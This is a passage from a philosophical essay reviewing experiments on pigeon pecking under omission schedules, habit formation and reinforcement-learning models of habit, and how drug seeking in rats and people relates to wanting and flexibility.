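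*Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that most of the pigeons kept pecking, though less than before, and only one got more than 90 percent of the food. In a later experiment with a slightly different procedure, Sanabria's group found much less persistent pecking, so pigeons' behavior evidently varies, as wasps' does.

In *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, Schwartz left the light on after a peck, and the pigeons still pecked in 50 to 66 percent of trials. This ruled out the explanation that they pecked because they liked turning the light off. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared a red light, where a peck canceled the food, with a white one, where pecking made no difference to the food. They matched how often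 food followed the two lights and found that pigeons are sensitive to whether a peck cancels the food, even though the rule doesn't stop them from pecking.

This suggests two influences on the pecking. Lesaint and colleagues built a computer model with one system that learns what each action leads to and another that attaches value to things that accompany food, such as a light. The model adds the two systems' outputs, weighting them differently for different birds. A simulated pigeon soon stops pecking if the first system has most of the weight, but loses almost half its food if the second does. Lesaint and colleagues chose the model's settings by hand to match the general pattern of results, so the fit doesn't prove that pigeons work this way. But the model shows how a bird could keep pecking even if it has learned that pecking cancels food and is choosing partly on that basis.

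Williams and Williams also gave pigeons a second light that came on with the first and that they could peck without losing food. The pigeons came to prefer it, and when the two lights swapped roles without warning, they soon switched. The model produces the same switch without any choice of means, although the behavior looks like a good example of changing means to keep an end. Food always follows the harmless light but follows the other only when the bird doesn't peck it, so the harmless light becomes more attractive.

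### Whether a belief could survive so much failure

Heyes and Dickinson hold that an animal that persists on an omission schedule fails their belief criterion, because its action can't depend on a belief that the action gets food. Allen and Bekoff objected that an animal can believe a method works even if the method is unreliable. Hershberger's chicks still got food in about 30 percent of trials, and perhaps that was enough to sustain such a belief, just as an angler who catches something on one trip in three doesn't conclude that fishing is useless.

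The comparison with the angler is not quite fair, because walking toward the cup never brought the chicks closer to it. When they succeeded, they did so by moving away from it. But a chick that had spent most of a minute running back and forth might easily have failed to notice which movement worked. Some chicks also had a misleading reason to persist. If they chased the cup and their moving surroundings to the end of the alley, the light went out and Hershberger put them back closer to the cup, up to five times in one trial.

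Heyes and Dickinson replied with results from a pigeon on an omission schedule, in which pecking cancels the food. At first the pigeon pecked in every trial and got nothing, so the light stopped signaling food and the pecking died away. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the light again, so it started pecking again. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and they say the cycle can often continue indefinitely.

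The timing of the pecks counts against Allen and Bekoff. If the pigeon pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, the pigeon resumed pecking after it had succeeded by holding back. It had therefore discovered the better strategy, and its experience of that strategy restored the pecking. The published record covers only one bird. The reply doesn't directly concern chicks, but the chicks that learned to walk to the tape and then began turning too early followed a somewhat similar course.

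The reply is convincing if the pigeon learned the belief from the results of pecking, but less convincing if the belief is one the pigeon can't change. Suppose pigeons have a built-in assumption that the way to get food is to peck at whatever goes with it. When food arrived while the pigeon was holding back, the pigeon would correctly learn that the light goes with food again, and the assumption would lead it to peck. This predicts the cycle that Heyes and Dickinson describe.

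But it isn't obvious what makes such an assumption a belief rather than a tendency to peck. A belief should affect more than pecking, so a pigeon that could not reach the light with its beak should try to touch it in some other way. If the pigeon lost interest in the light when full, that would be weaker evidence, since simple conditioned responses can also weaken when an animal is full, as Hurley points out. The results with red and white lights also suggest that experience reduces the pecking to some extent, which would not happen if the belief were unchangeable.

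Allen and Bekoff also object that a behavior can be a sign of a mental state even if the state doesn't make the behavior rational. Heyes and Dickinson accept that this is possible, but ask how an observer could distinguish such behavior from behavior that involves no beliefs or desires. They conclude that only behavior that makes sense in light of a state's content can show that the state has any content. This seems right as a claim about evidence. Pecking on an omission schedule can't show that a pigeon wants food, just as the patient's blinking can't show that he wants the eye test to end.

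A pigeon's other behavior can show that it wants food. Pigeons can learn to peck a key when pecking produces food, and at least one of Williams and Williams's birds learned to get nearly all its food by not pecking. The best explanation for most of the others is probably that they wanted the food, but this desire only partly controlled their pecking. They would be counterexamples to the flexibility criterion only if everything else they did to get food were equally rigid.

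## Habits: whether an automatic act expresses a want

People's wants can fail to control their habits, much as the pigeons' wants failed to control their pecking. *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action* (Kalis and Ometto, 2019) describes someone who goes running every morning at nine. Eventually she reaches for her running shoes as soon as the clock shows nine, and she may do so even the day after seriously injuring her knee. She doesn't want to run on an injured knee, but reaching for the shoes seems quite unlike a knee-jerk reflex, and she wouldn't have formed the habit if she hadn't wanted to run.

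In psychology, a habitual act doesn't depend on the person currently wanting its result. But if a runner reaches for her shoes at the same time every morning, then on days when her knee is fine and she wants to run, nobody watching can tell whether that want or the time of day makes her reach for them.

### A want behind the act and a want behind the habit

Suppose that in January a man instructs his bank to make a monthly payment to a charity. The March payment goes out because of that instruction, and it would go out even if he had lost interest in the charity by then. If he still cares about the charity, the payment serves a want he has in March, but that want did not help cause it.

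The runner's habit may be like the bank payment. She ran on enough mornings to form the habit because she wanted to run, and she may still have that want as a standing one, which persists when she isn't thinking about running. But having the want doesn't mean that it causes her to reach for her shoes today. Alternatively, the want may still cause her to run every morning, and with practice she has only stopped needing to think about it.

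When circumstances change, the want that explains how a habit formed may not explain why someone still acts on it. Kalis and Ometto retell a story about Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched off in perfect formation. At their home base, marching in formation was part of being a good soldier. In Cuba they wanted to pass unnoticed, and marching in formation made that harder. If the story is true, a want they had at home explains how they acquired the habit, but nothing they wanted in Cuba explains why they marched that way there.

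Researchers disagree about which pattern is typical. Kalis and Ometto report that some treat habitual behavior as the automatic pursuit of a goal, while others think it is goal-directed only in a derivative sense, because it grew out of behavior that once had a goal. Three accounts of what drives a habit differ on this question.

### Links that repetition strengthens

On the simplest account, a habit is a link between a situation and a response, and it grows stronger whenever the person makes that response in that situation, whatever comes of it. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig turned this idea into a mathematical model that contains no values. Each response has a strength H in each situation, and the strength changes by the rule:

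> H ← H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 if the person has just made the response and 0 if they have made a different one, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast H changes. If α is 0.1 and H starts at 0, ten repetitions in a row raise H to about 0.65, regardless of how much reward they brought. Rewards still affect H indirectly, because people are more likely to repeat responses that were rewarded.

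Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested whether repetition strengthens habits by varying how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. The more often people had chosen a response in training, the stronger their habit was in a later test. This kind of habit was only weakly related to the habits that value-based measures detect. The result supports a role for repetition, though it doesn't show that repetition is the only cause of habits.

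If a habit is only a link of this kind, a habitual act expresses neither a want for its result nor a want to perform the act for its own sake. Someone who types their old password after changing it doesn't want to type it. They do so because they have typed it many times.

### Values that are out of date

The second account comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how systems can learn from rewards. A "model-free" learner keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action has brought. A "model-based" learner has a model of what each action leads to, and uses it to work out the action's value when choosing. Many psychologists use model-free learning as a theory of habit and model-based learning as a theory of goal-directed action.

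In the simplest case, a model-free learner stores one value, Q, for each action. After receiving a reward r, it updates Q by the rule:

> Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The difference in brackets is how far the reward exceeded or fell short of the stored value. Suppose a rat gets a pellet worth 10 each time it presses a lever, α is 0.2, and Q starts at 0. The first press raises Q to 2, the second raises it to 3.6, and after twenty presses it is about 9.9. An experimenter then devalues the pellets to −5 while the rat is away from the lever. Q changes only when the rat presses, so it is still 9.9 when the lever returns, and a model-free rat presses as readily as before. A model-based rat works out that pressing would bring a pellet now worth −5, so it doesn't press.

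If the lever delivered pellets again, the model-free rat would gradually learn its mistake, with Q falling to 6.9 after the first press and just below zero after the fifth. If no pellets came, r would be 0 and the first press would lower Q to 7.9. Q would fall just as far in a rat that still liked pellets, so the two rats would still press at the same rate as each other. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that a model-free system can't adjust to a change until it has experienced the consequences.

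Models of this type also allow both systems to influence one choice. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* treats the overall value of an action as a weighted average of the two systems' values. If the planning system has 80 percent of the weight, pressing is worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 9.9, or about −2, and the rat refrains. If it has only 30 percent, pressing is worth about 5.4 and the rat presses. The rat's aversion to the pellets is equally strong in both cases and makes pressing less attractive in both, but in the second case the stored value outweighs it.

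It isn't obvious whether a stored value amounts to a want. Q is the value of pressing, not of pellets, and a rat could have a high Q for pressing without any idea that pressing brings pellets. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* notes that agents of this kind choose by expected long-run value rather than by what suits their current needs and desires. Q seems more like last week's shopping list than a want, though one could say that the rat wants to press. The list is evidence only of what the shopper wanted when she wrote it, and she may buy milk because it is on the list even though she has plenty at home.

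A model-free learner can still look flexible. If it has explored a maze until it has stored a value for every turn at every junction, it can find the food from wherever it starts, which is plasticity. If someone then closes a passage, it will keep trying that passage until enough failures have lowered the stored value. A model-based learner that has seen the barrier can plan a way round it at once. The model-free learner resembles Bennett's "behaviorally frozen" animals, which have a separate built-in response for every situation, except that it can eventually replace a response that has stopped working.

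Butlin, who denies that hunger is a desire, argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons. On this view, the maze learner that has only stored values could be a minimal agent. Whether it wants the food is still an open question, because the food affects its decisions only through the values of the turns that have led to it.

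There is also some doubt about whether stored values explain human habits. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) found that people who relied more on model-based learning were better at giving up a response once its reward had lost its value. If model-free learning produces habits, people who relied more on it should have been worse at this, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) points out that studies of this kind found no such relationship.

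### Goals that are still at work

Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska defend a third account, on which goals drive habitual behavior as they drive other behavior. When the runner reaches for her shoes, she is pursuing her goal of going for a run, and practice has made the pursuit quick and effortless. If she reaches for them when her knee is injured, a defender of this account can say that she has forgotten the injury for a moment, during which she wants to run and believes that she can.

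Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reply that a place, a time of day or the previous step in a sequence can trigger a habit directly, without activating any goal. They distinguish habits from automatic behavior that depends on a goal, such as when someone who is late for a train speeds up without noticing. That person would not hurry down the same street on a day with no train to catch. By contrast, if Wood and colleagues are right, nine o'clock can prompt the runner to reach for her shoes whether or not she has any thought of running.

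De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment that seems to support Wood's view. People who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat stale popcorn there, but the strength of their habit did not predict how much stale popcorn they ate in a meeting room. Stale popcorn tastes no better in a cinema, so the setting seems to have made the difference. A goal theorist could reply that the cinema activates a goal that stale popcorn still serves, such as having something to nibble during the film. That is possible, but without evidence of the goal other than the eating, the reply would fit any result.

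*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* suggests that researchers should ask which part of the process depends on goals, since asking whether habits depend on goals is too crude. For instance, the runner may need a goal to begin her morning routine but not to carry out each step.

| What drives the habit | Effect of no longer wanting the result | Does the act express a want for the result? |
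|---|---|---|
| A link that repetition strengthened | None, unless something else stops the act | No |
| A stored value | None until the person experiences the changed result | No, though it reflects past rewards |
| A goal | The habit weakens once the person registers the change | Yes |

### Looking for habits in the laboratory

These accounts make different predictions about people who have practiced a response and then lost interest in its reward, but experimenters have had great trouble getting people into that state.

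One way to study habits in people is to put them under stress. In *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, Schwabe and Wolf (2009) had some students hold a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while a stranger watched and filmed them. Other students held a hand in warm water with nobody watching. All of them then made 225 choices between pairs of symbols on a screen. One symbol brought a sip of chocolate milk half the time, and another brought a sip of orange juice half the time. Afterwards each student ate either chocolate pudding or oranges until they wanted no more, then chose between the symbols again, this time without getting either drink.

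Among the 60 students in the final analysis, the unstressed ones chose a drink's symbol less often after eating food that matched the drink. The stressed ones kept choosing it as often as the other drink's symbol. Schwabe and Wolf concluded that stress promotes habits at the expense of goal-directed action.

Schwabe and Wolf also asked the students which symbol had produced which drink. Of the 31 unstressed students, 18 answered correctly, compared with only 8 of the 29 stressed students. Someone who is sick of chocolate but doesn't know which symbol brings chocolate milk doesn't know which symbol to avoid. So some of the stressed students may have lacked a belief about how to get what they wanted, and their behavior is weak evidence of whether their wants could still control their choices.

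The result has also proved hard to repeat. In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated two of Schwabe and Wolf's studies as exactly as they could, with 80 and 95 people, and found that stress did not make behavior more habitual. But even the unstressed people failed to favor the drink they should still have wanted, so the comparison could not show whether stress had made anyone less goal-directed. An earlier study with a similar task, described in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, had found that people did choose an action less after eating their fill of the food it produced.

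Smeets and colleagues suspect that eating to fullness didn't make the target drink less appealing. In their first study, hunger fell from 57 to 8 on a 100-point scale, but people still rated the target drink's pleasantness between 76 and 79, not significantly lower than the other drink's. If they still liked the target drink, the fact that they kept choosing it wasn't evidence of habit.

### Thousands of presses

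In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the first success at creating a habit in people through practice. Their participants pressed keys to earn two snacks while in a brain scanner. One group of 16 trained for one day and another of 15 for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterwards, but the three-day group kept pressing, as rats do after long training with one lever.

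De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to show that more practice makes people less sensitive to the value of a reward. In the last two attempts, they followed Tricomi's procedure closely, but without a scanner.

| Task | People | Training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
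| Pressing a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture |
| Pressing a key for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| Pressing a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, for example, the experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told participants that it could no longer shock them. Participants then cut their responses to that wrist's signal by 74 percent, but their responses to the other wrist's signal by only 2 percent. Extra training made no significant difference to this contrast in any of the five experiments. In each of the last three, the data were about four times as likely if training had no such effect as if it had one. The two pedal experiments gave much weaker evidence against an effect.

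People continued to respond somewhat for devalued rewards, especially snacks, so de Wit and colleagues don't deny that participants may have formed habits. They point out that the test can't show whether a person who persists has a strong habit or is just poor at goal-directed control. Three days may also be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average, with a range from 18 to 254.

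Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found no effect of longer training with Tricomi's task, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Most of their participants did not change their behavior after devaluation, even with short training, so they suggested that the task may create habits in just one day.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many people who kept pressing for a snack when full still wanted it. A person who is full may press for crisps to eat later, or because pressing is less boring than doing nothing. The researchers therefore replaced snacks with money. Their 107 students pressed keys to earn images of gold and diamonds, which were worth the same amount. After training, a message announced a crisis in which one of the two would now lose them money.

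Students who trained for three days responded to this change at least as much as students who trained for one. Of the 107 students, 71 clearly shifted their pressing away from the costly item, including 40 of the 52 with long training but only 31 of the 55 with short training. This is the reverse of what a theory of habit would predict. The other 36 adjusted less, though most adjusted somewhat, and they tended to rate the costly item as more pleasant than the others did. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that some of them had misunderstood the announcement. When they reanalyzed the data from Pool's and Gera's teams, they again found that people who changed their behavior less had lost less of their liking for the snack.

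The correlations were modest, between 0.2 and 0.32, so leftover wants probably don't explain every case of persistence. But they are a reason not to conclude too quickly that someone is acting without a want. A person may press for a snack that the experimenter regards as worthless because it still has some value to them.

### Too little time to stop

Human habits may form easily but be hard to detect, because people are good at overriding them. *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues, 2019) tested for habits by giving people very little time to respond. Participants practiced responses to four images for four days. Hardwick and colleagues then swapped the correct responses for two of the images, and participants learned the new arrangement before the test.

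Participants gave the new response when they had plenty of time. They were most likely to give the old one when they had to respond between about 300 and 600 milliseconds after the image appeared. Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a model in which people prepare the habitual response quickly and automatically, then replace it with the response that suits their goal if there is time.

Unlike devaluation, this test changes which response is correct, not how much anyone values the result. It provides a clearer case of an act that can't be explained by a want for its result. The participants wanted to respond correctly and had learned how, so they neither wanted to give the old response nor believed it was right.

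The participants' desire to do what the experimenter had asked still helped to cause their responses. They would have ignored the same images on a poster at a bus stop. This desire explains why they responded at all, but not why they gave the old response, which was due to habit. Philosophers often say that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. This seems a good example, since the participants intentionally responded to the image but did not intentionally give the old response.

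### Whether habitual acts are actions

Habits may bypass what people want, but Bill Pollard holds that habitual acts are still actions, rather than things that just happen to people, because the agent can intervene. On his view, they are automatic in the sense that the agent does not deliberate about whether to perform them. Someone who puts the kettle on every morning without thinking can stop halfway if a guest asks for juice, but can't stop a hiccup in the same way.

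Pollard's condition gives a sensible result when applied to Hardwick's participants. They could block the old response when they had time, but apparently couldn't do so reliably with only half a second. Whether a habitual act is under someone's control can therefore depend on how quickly it happens, and the same habit might produce an action on one occasion and something closer to a slip on another.

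Christos Douskos disputes the other half of Pollard's view, that habitual acts can't come from deliberation. His example is Helen, who always stays at the same hotel in London. She learns that other hotels are cheaper and thinks carefully about which to choose, but decides on her usual one because years of staying there have made it feel like home. Douskos thinks she acts out of habit even though she has deliberated. Hornett (2023), in *The Force of Habit*, agrees with Douskos's conclusion but doesn't consider the example decisive, and adds four more cases.

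Hornett also proposes that the force of habit is a feeling of familiarity with the usual course of action, and that this feeling reveals a reason to do the usual thing again. If so, Helen's habit has given her a new want. She may first have chosen the hotel because it was near a client, but now she wants to stay there because she always does.

Helen's want is very flexible. If the hotel's website were down, she would telephone, and if the hotel replaced its comfortable rooms with bunk beds, she would probably go elsewhere. A psychologist would call her choice goal-directed. Her case shows that "she did it out of habit" and "she did it because she wanted to" can both be true. But it doesn't show that a response triggered by a situation alone can express a want, because Douskos and Hornett are describing habits in the everyday sense, which includes much that psychologists exclude.

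Kalis and Ometto ask whether people act for reasons when they act without deliberation, as when the runner reaches for her running shoes. According to the causal theory of action, which many philosophers and psychologists accept, someone acts for a reason only if the reason causes the act in the right way. On this theory, if the clock causes the runner to reach for her shoes and her wish to run does not, she does not reach for them for a reason, even when doing so is sensible.

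Some causal theorists, including Peter Railton and Nomy Arpaly, reply that a reason can cause an act without the agent being aware of it, so the runner's goal would be causing her act unconsciously. Kalis and Ometto object that this can look ad hoc, because it introduces unconscious causes in exactly the cases where the theory would otherwise be wrong. Kruglanski and Szumowska's account faces the same objection, although experiments could provide independent evidence of an unconscious goal. For instance, if someone stopped reaching as soon as she lost interest in running, that would be good evidence that her interest had been causing the reaching.

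Kalis and Ometto raise another objection, based on an example of Davidson's. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. This want, and the thought that he could satisfy it by letting go, make him so nervous that he lets go. So his want caused the act, but he did not let go for a reason. Davidson's explanation is that the want did not cause the act through practical reasoning. But causal theorists who count habitual acts as done for reasons can't easily give this explanation, because they argue that acting for a reason doesn't require any conscious reasoning.

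Kalis and Ometto prefer an approach that comes from Anscombe, who held that an act is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. If someone asks the runner why she is reaching for her shoes, she can say that she is going for a run. A man whose leg has just jerked can't give that kind of answer. This seems a fair way to distinguish the two, but the runner's answer doesn't show that a want moved her. Michael Brownstein has suggested that people often make up explanations of their habits afterwards, and that these explanations don't track what caused the behavior. For example, the runner with the injured knee might start to say that she is going for a run before remembering that she isn't.

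### Habits that a want keeps in check

Pollard's idea of intervention suggests that a want can control a habit without setting it off each time. In Harry Frankfurt's example, a driver coasts downhill and does nothing because the speed and direction suit him. Gravity moves the car, but the driver is still in control, because he would brake or steer if he needed to.

Suppose a woman locks her front door every night on her way to bed. The sight of the door may be enough to start her hand moving, and she may not remember having locked it. One night the key jams. She notices that the door isn't locked, tries the bolt, and finally wedges a chair under the handle. If she had only a link between seeing the door and turning her wrist, she might have twisted the key for a while and gone upstairs. Her want for a secure house guided what she did after the key jammed, even if it didn't start her turning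 the key.

How she responds when the key jams is much better evidence of what she wants than her routine on an ordinary night. That routine is rigid, and it would look the same if she had long ago stopped caring whether the door was locked. She still meets the flexibility criterion, because she can secure the house in other ways.

None of the laboratory studies includes a person who wanted something, pursued it by habit and had no other way to act on that want when the habit failed. Hardwick's participants gave the correct response when they had time, and Vázquez-Millán's students mostly stopped pressing for what would cost them money. The runner, too, can put her shoes back and go for a swim once she remembers her knee.

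## Drug craving: a fixed end pursued by changing means

People often call smoking a habit, and some smoking is habitual in the psychologist's sense. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) quotes an example from the psychologist Edwin Guthrie. Guthrie was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He was so used to lighting a cigarette after eating that he had lit one without noticing.

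A smoker who runs out of cigarettes at midnight, by contrast, may search her coat pockets, walk to a gas station and, if it is closed, ask a stranger for a cigarette. Like Romeo, she keeps the same end and changes her means as each one fails.

Addiction is a standard example of compulsion, meaning behavior that continues despite serious harm or the person's own wish to stop. This definition leaves open whether the person can change their methods. Addiction might be a case of wanting without flexibility if it consists mainly of acts like Guthrie's. But if it is more like the midnight search, only the end is fixed, which the flexibility criterion allows.

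### Three accounts of why people keep taking drugs

The neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins hold that drug seeking starts as a goal-directed action, turns into a habit and can then become a compulsion. Hogarth (2020) describes these stages in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*. At first a person seeks a drug because they expect it to be good. Each dose also strengthens a link between drug cues, such as the sight of a pipe, and the response that usually follows them. Eventually drug seeking becomes a habit, which would still weaken if the drug were repeatedly disappointing. In the compulsive stage, drug seeking persists despite repeated disappointment.

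Robinson and Berridge think the main problem is too much motivation. They distinguish liking a drug, which is the pleasure it gives, from the pull that the drug and its cues exert, which they call "wanting" or incentive salience. "Wanting" depends on the brain chemical dopamine, whereas liking does not. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never pursued food of their own accord, but they still licked their lips as other rats do when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to drug cues for months or years, so "wanting" grows even if liking doesn't. A ten-year study found that people who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

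Hogarth argues that people with addictions choose drugs mostly because they expect a lot from them, especially when they are distressed. At those moments the drug outweighs a job, a family or a plan to quit. In one experiment, smokers smoked as much as they wanted, and the researchers then put them in a good or bad mood. Those in a good mood chose tobacco over food less often than before, while those whose mood got worse chose it more often, although they had just smoked.

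The accounts lead to different expectations about what people will do when their usual way of getting a drug fails.

| Account | What drives drug seeking | If the usual way fails |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Cues that trigger a practiced response | The person repeats the response, at least until failure weakens it |
| Incentive salience | A strong pull toward the drug and its cues | The person looks for another way, but cues may distract them |
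| Goal-directed choice | The value the person expects from the drug | The person does whatever they believe will work, if it still seems worth it |

All three could be true of one person, who might find a new dealer because of a strong craving and then prepare the dose by habit. So it matters whether an experiment concerns seeking a drug or taking it.

### Rats that had to solve a new puzzle every day

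In most animal experiments on addiction, the animal gets the drug by repeating the same response, which encourages habits. People who buy illegal drugs have to find money, locate a seller and negotiate, often in difficult circumstances. Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues designed a rat task closer to what these buyers do in *Are cocaine-seeking "habits" necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?* (2017).

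Their 34 rats first learned to press a "taking" lever for infusions of cocaine. Then, on 20 days spread over four weeks, the taking lever stayed out of reach until the rat solved a puzzle. The chamber contained a wheel, a second lever and a hole for the rat's nose, and after the first three days each puzzle involved two of these. On the fifteenth day, for example, the rat had to press the second lever four times, which produced a tone, and then turn the wheel twice. If it pressed a fifth time, or poked its nose in the hole instead of turning the wheel, it had to start again. Solving the puzzle gave the rat access to the taking lever for five minutes, followed by a 25-minute break. The rat faced the same puzzle up to ten times in a day and a new one the next day, and the puzzles gradually got harder.

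The rats did better at the end of each day than at the beginning, but even then only about 45 percent of their responses were correct, and they started each new puzzle no better than they had started the last. Yet they worked faster as the weeks went by, even though they had to start again more and more often.

The rats also developed several signs of addiction. Their daily cocaine intake rose. The 15 rats that completed all the tests became willing to press more for their preferred amount of cocaine as the number of lever presses required went up. After a week in which pressing the taking lever produced nothing, they pressed it again just to turn on a light that had accompanied the cocaine.

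Singer and colleagues classed five of these 15 rats as prone to addiction because they scored in the top third on at least two of three measures: how hard they would work for cocaine, how much shock they would endure for it, and how long they kept pressing when no cocaine came. The cut-offs partly determine how many rats qualify, so this doesn't show that a third of rats are vulnerable. The five also endured more shock after the puzzles than before, but the researchers had selected them partly for enduring a lot of shock at the end. Across all 15 rats, the amount of shock endured didn't change significantly overall. The rise in effort is better evidence because it occurred in both groups.

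Several findings suggest that the rats weren't solving the puzzles out of habit. Twelve other rats learned to solve similar puzzles for food pellets, and they made fewer attempts when they were full. When Singer and colleagues left out the tones that marked each completed step, the cocaine rats' efforts dropped sharply. Blocking dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, also reduced their efforts. Blocking it in the dorsolateral striatum did not, although habit theorists expect that region to take over as drug seeking becomes habitual.

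However, Singer and colleagues never made cocaine less attractive to see whether the rats would stop working for it. A rat that kept trying would also eventually get cocaine without solving the puzzle, because after 10 or 15 minutes its next attempt brought out the taking lever anyway. The best evidence that the rats adapted their methods is therefore their improvement during each day, as they learned which responses worked.

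The experiment shows that rats can develop addiction-like behavior without a fixed routine for seeking the drug. The puzzles may still have made a difference, since no group got cocaine in the usual way for comparison. Habits may also matter once the drug is available. The rats usually took four or five infusions in the first minute and then largely stopped, which Singer and colleagues think would be odd for a habit, but they did not test this.

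Human craving can also lead to considerable planning. Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to crave the medication that raises their dopamine, and Robinson and Berridge report that they sometimes visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. These patients don't necessarily like the medication more than other patients do, but they pursue it in more than one way.

### Whether drug seeking depends on what the drug is worth

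Someone who improvises is probably trying to get something, but outcome devaluation tests more directly whether a want controls their behavior. Hogarth reviews four animal experiments that provide some of the best evidence for the habit account. The animals learned to get a drug with one response and food with another, in separate sessions. Devaluing the food made the animals work less for it, but devaluing the drug didn't change how much they worked for it.

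Hogarth doubts that habits like these explain much human addiction. They usually appear only when an animal has a single lever, and they disappear once the response starts producing the devalued drug again. People who use drugs generally have other options, and their efforts to get a drug usually succeed, so they would soon notice if the drug became less attractive.

Hogarth also counts 11 devaluation tests with human drug users. Eight found no evidence that users were more prone to habit than other people, or that more dependent users were more prone to it than less dependent ones. In the other three, the participants who seemed habitual also knew less about how the task worked. Like some of Schwabe and Wolf's stressed students, they may not have known which response to avoid.

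This count is less decisive than it looks, because only three of the 11 tests offered a drug as a reward, and their participants were young adult smokers rather than patients. These smokers chose tobacco less often after smoking, seeing health warnings or taking nicotine through the nose. The other tests used snacks, drinks, pictures of fruit, or unpleasant events such as shocks. Most of these are evidence against the idea that drug users generally act out of habit, but someone could choose sensibly between chocolate and water and still smoke out of habit.

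People can also work for a drug without realizing it. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users felt no effect from either, said both were placebos and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge interpret this as "wanting" without conscious desire.

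If this is wanting, it doesn't fit the belief version of the action-based theory, because the users apparently didn't believe that one button was a better way of getting cocaine. A stored value for pressing that button would explain the result just as well, without assuming that they wanted cocaine. The same people certainly wanted cocaine on other occasions and could pursue it in other ways.

### Seeking cocaine despite shocks

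Many people continue to use a drug that they know is harming them. Experimenters study this in rats by giving them mild foot shocks when they seek or take cocaine. *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* describes a procedure in which, after 100 days of taking cocaine but not after 40, 20 percent of rats kept responding for it despite the shocks. In another procedure, seeking cocaine led unpredictably to a shock on half of the trials and to a chance to take cocaine on the rest. Rats that had used cocaine only briefly all stopped seeking it. *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits* reports a more recent experiment in which 18 percent of rats were highly persistent, 41 percent were intermediate and 41 percent showed little persistence.

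Persisting through shocks can be a sign of strong desire rather than rigid means. If Romeo cut his hands on broken glass at the top of the wall and climbed over anyway, we would conclude he badly wanted to reach Juliet, not that he couldn't think of another way. Hogarth found 15 animal studies that compared persistence under punishment with a separate measure of the drug's value, such as how hard the animals would work for it. In 11 of them, the more persistent animals also valued the drug more.

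McNally, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues (2023), in *Pathways to the persistence of drug use despite its adverse consequences*, distinguish recognizing a drug's harmful consequences, judging how bad they are and responding to them. A rat might therefore keep pressing a lever for cocaine because it hasn't learned that pressing brings shocks, because the cocaine seems worth the pain, or because it fails to act on what it knows and cares about. The rat lacks a belief in the first case and has a strong want in the second. Its behavior looks rigid, in the sense of not adjusting to its beliefs and wants, only in the third.

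There is some evidence for the first explanation. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, argue that animals are insensitive to punishment because they fail to learn which action causes it, rather than because they are strongly attracted to the reward or indifferent to pain. However, this line of work used food as the reward, so the explanation may not extend to cocaine.

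*Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* (Jones, Paladino and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for the third. The researchers trained 54 rats to press a "seeking" lever, which brought out a second lever that delivered cocaine. Then, for four days, seeking presses led to a shock on a random third of trials, although cocaine was still available. Rats counted as resistant if, on the fourth day, they completed at least 65 percent of their usual number of trials.

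Before and after these four days, Jones and colleagues tested whether the rats' seeking depended on the value of cocaine. They gave each rat enough cocaine to satisfy it, then counted its presses on the seeking lever for ten minutes with no more cocaine available. They compared this count with one from a day when the rat received no cocaine beforehand.

| Rats | Pressed less when sated, before the shocks? | Pressed less when sated, after the shocks? |
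|---|---|---|
| Males that cut back under shock | No | Yes |
| Males that resisted shock | No | No |
| Females that cut back under shock | Yes | Yes |
| Females that resisted shock | No | No |

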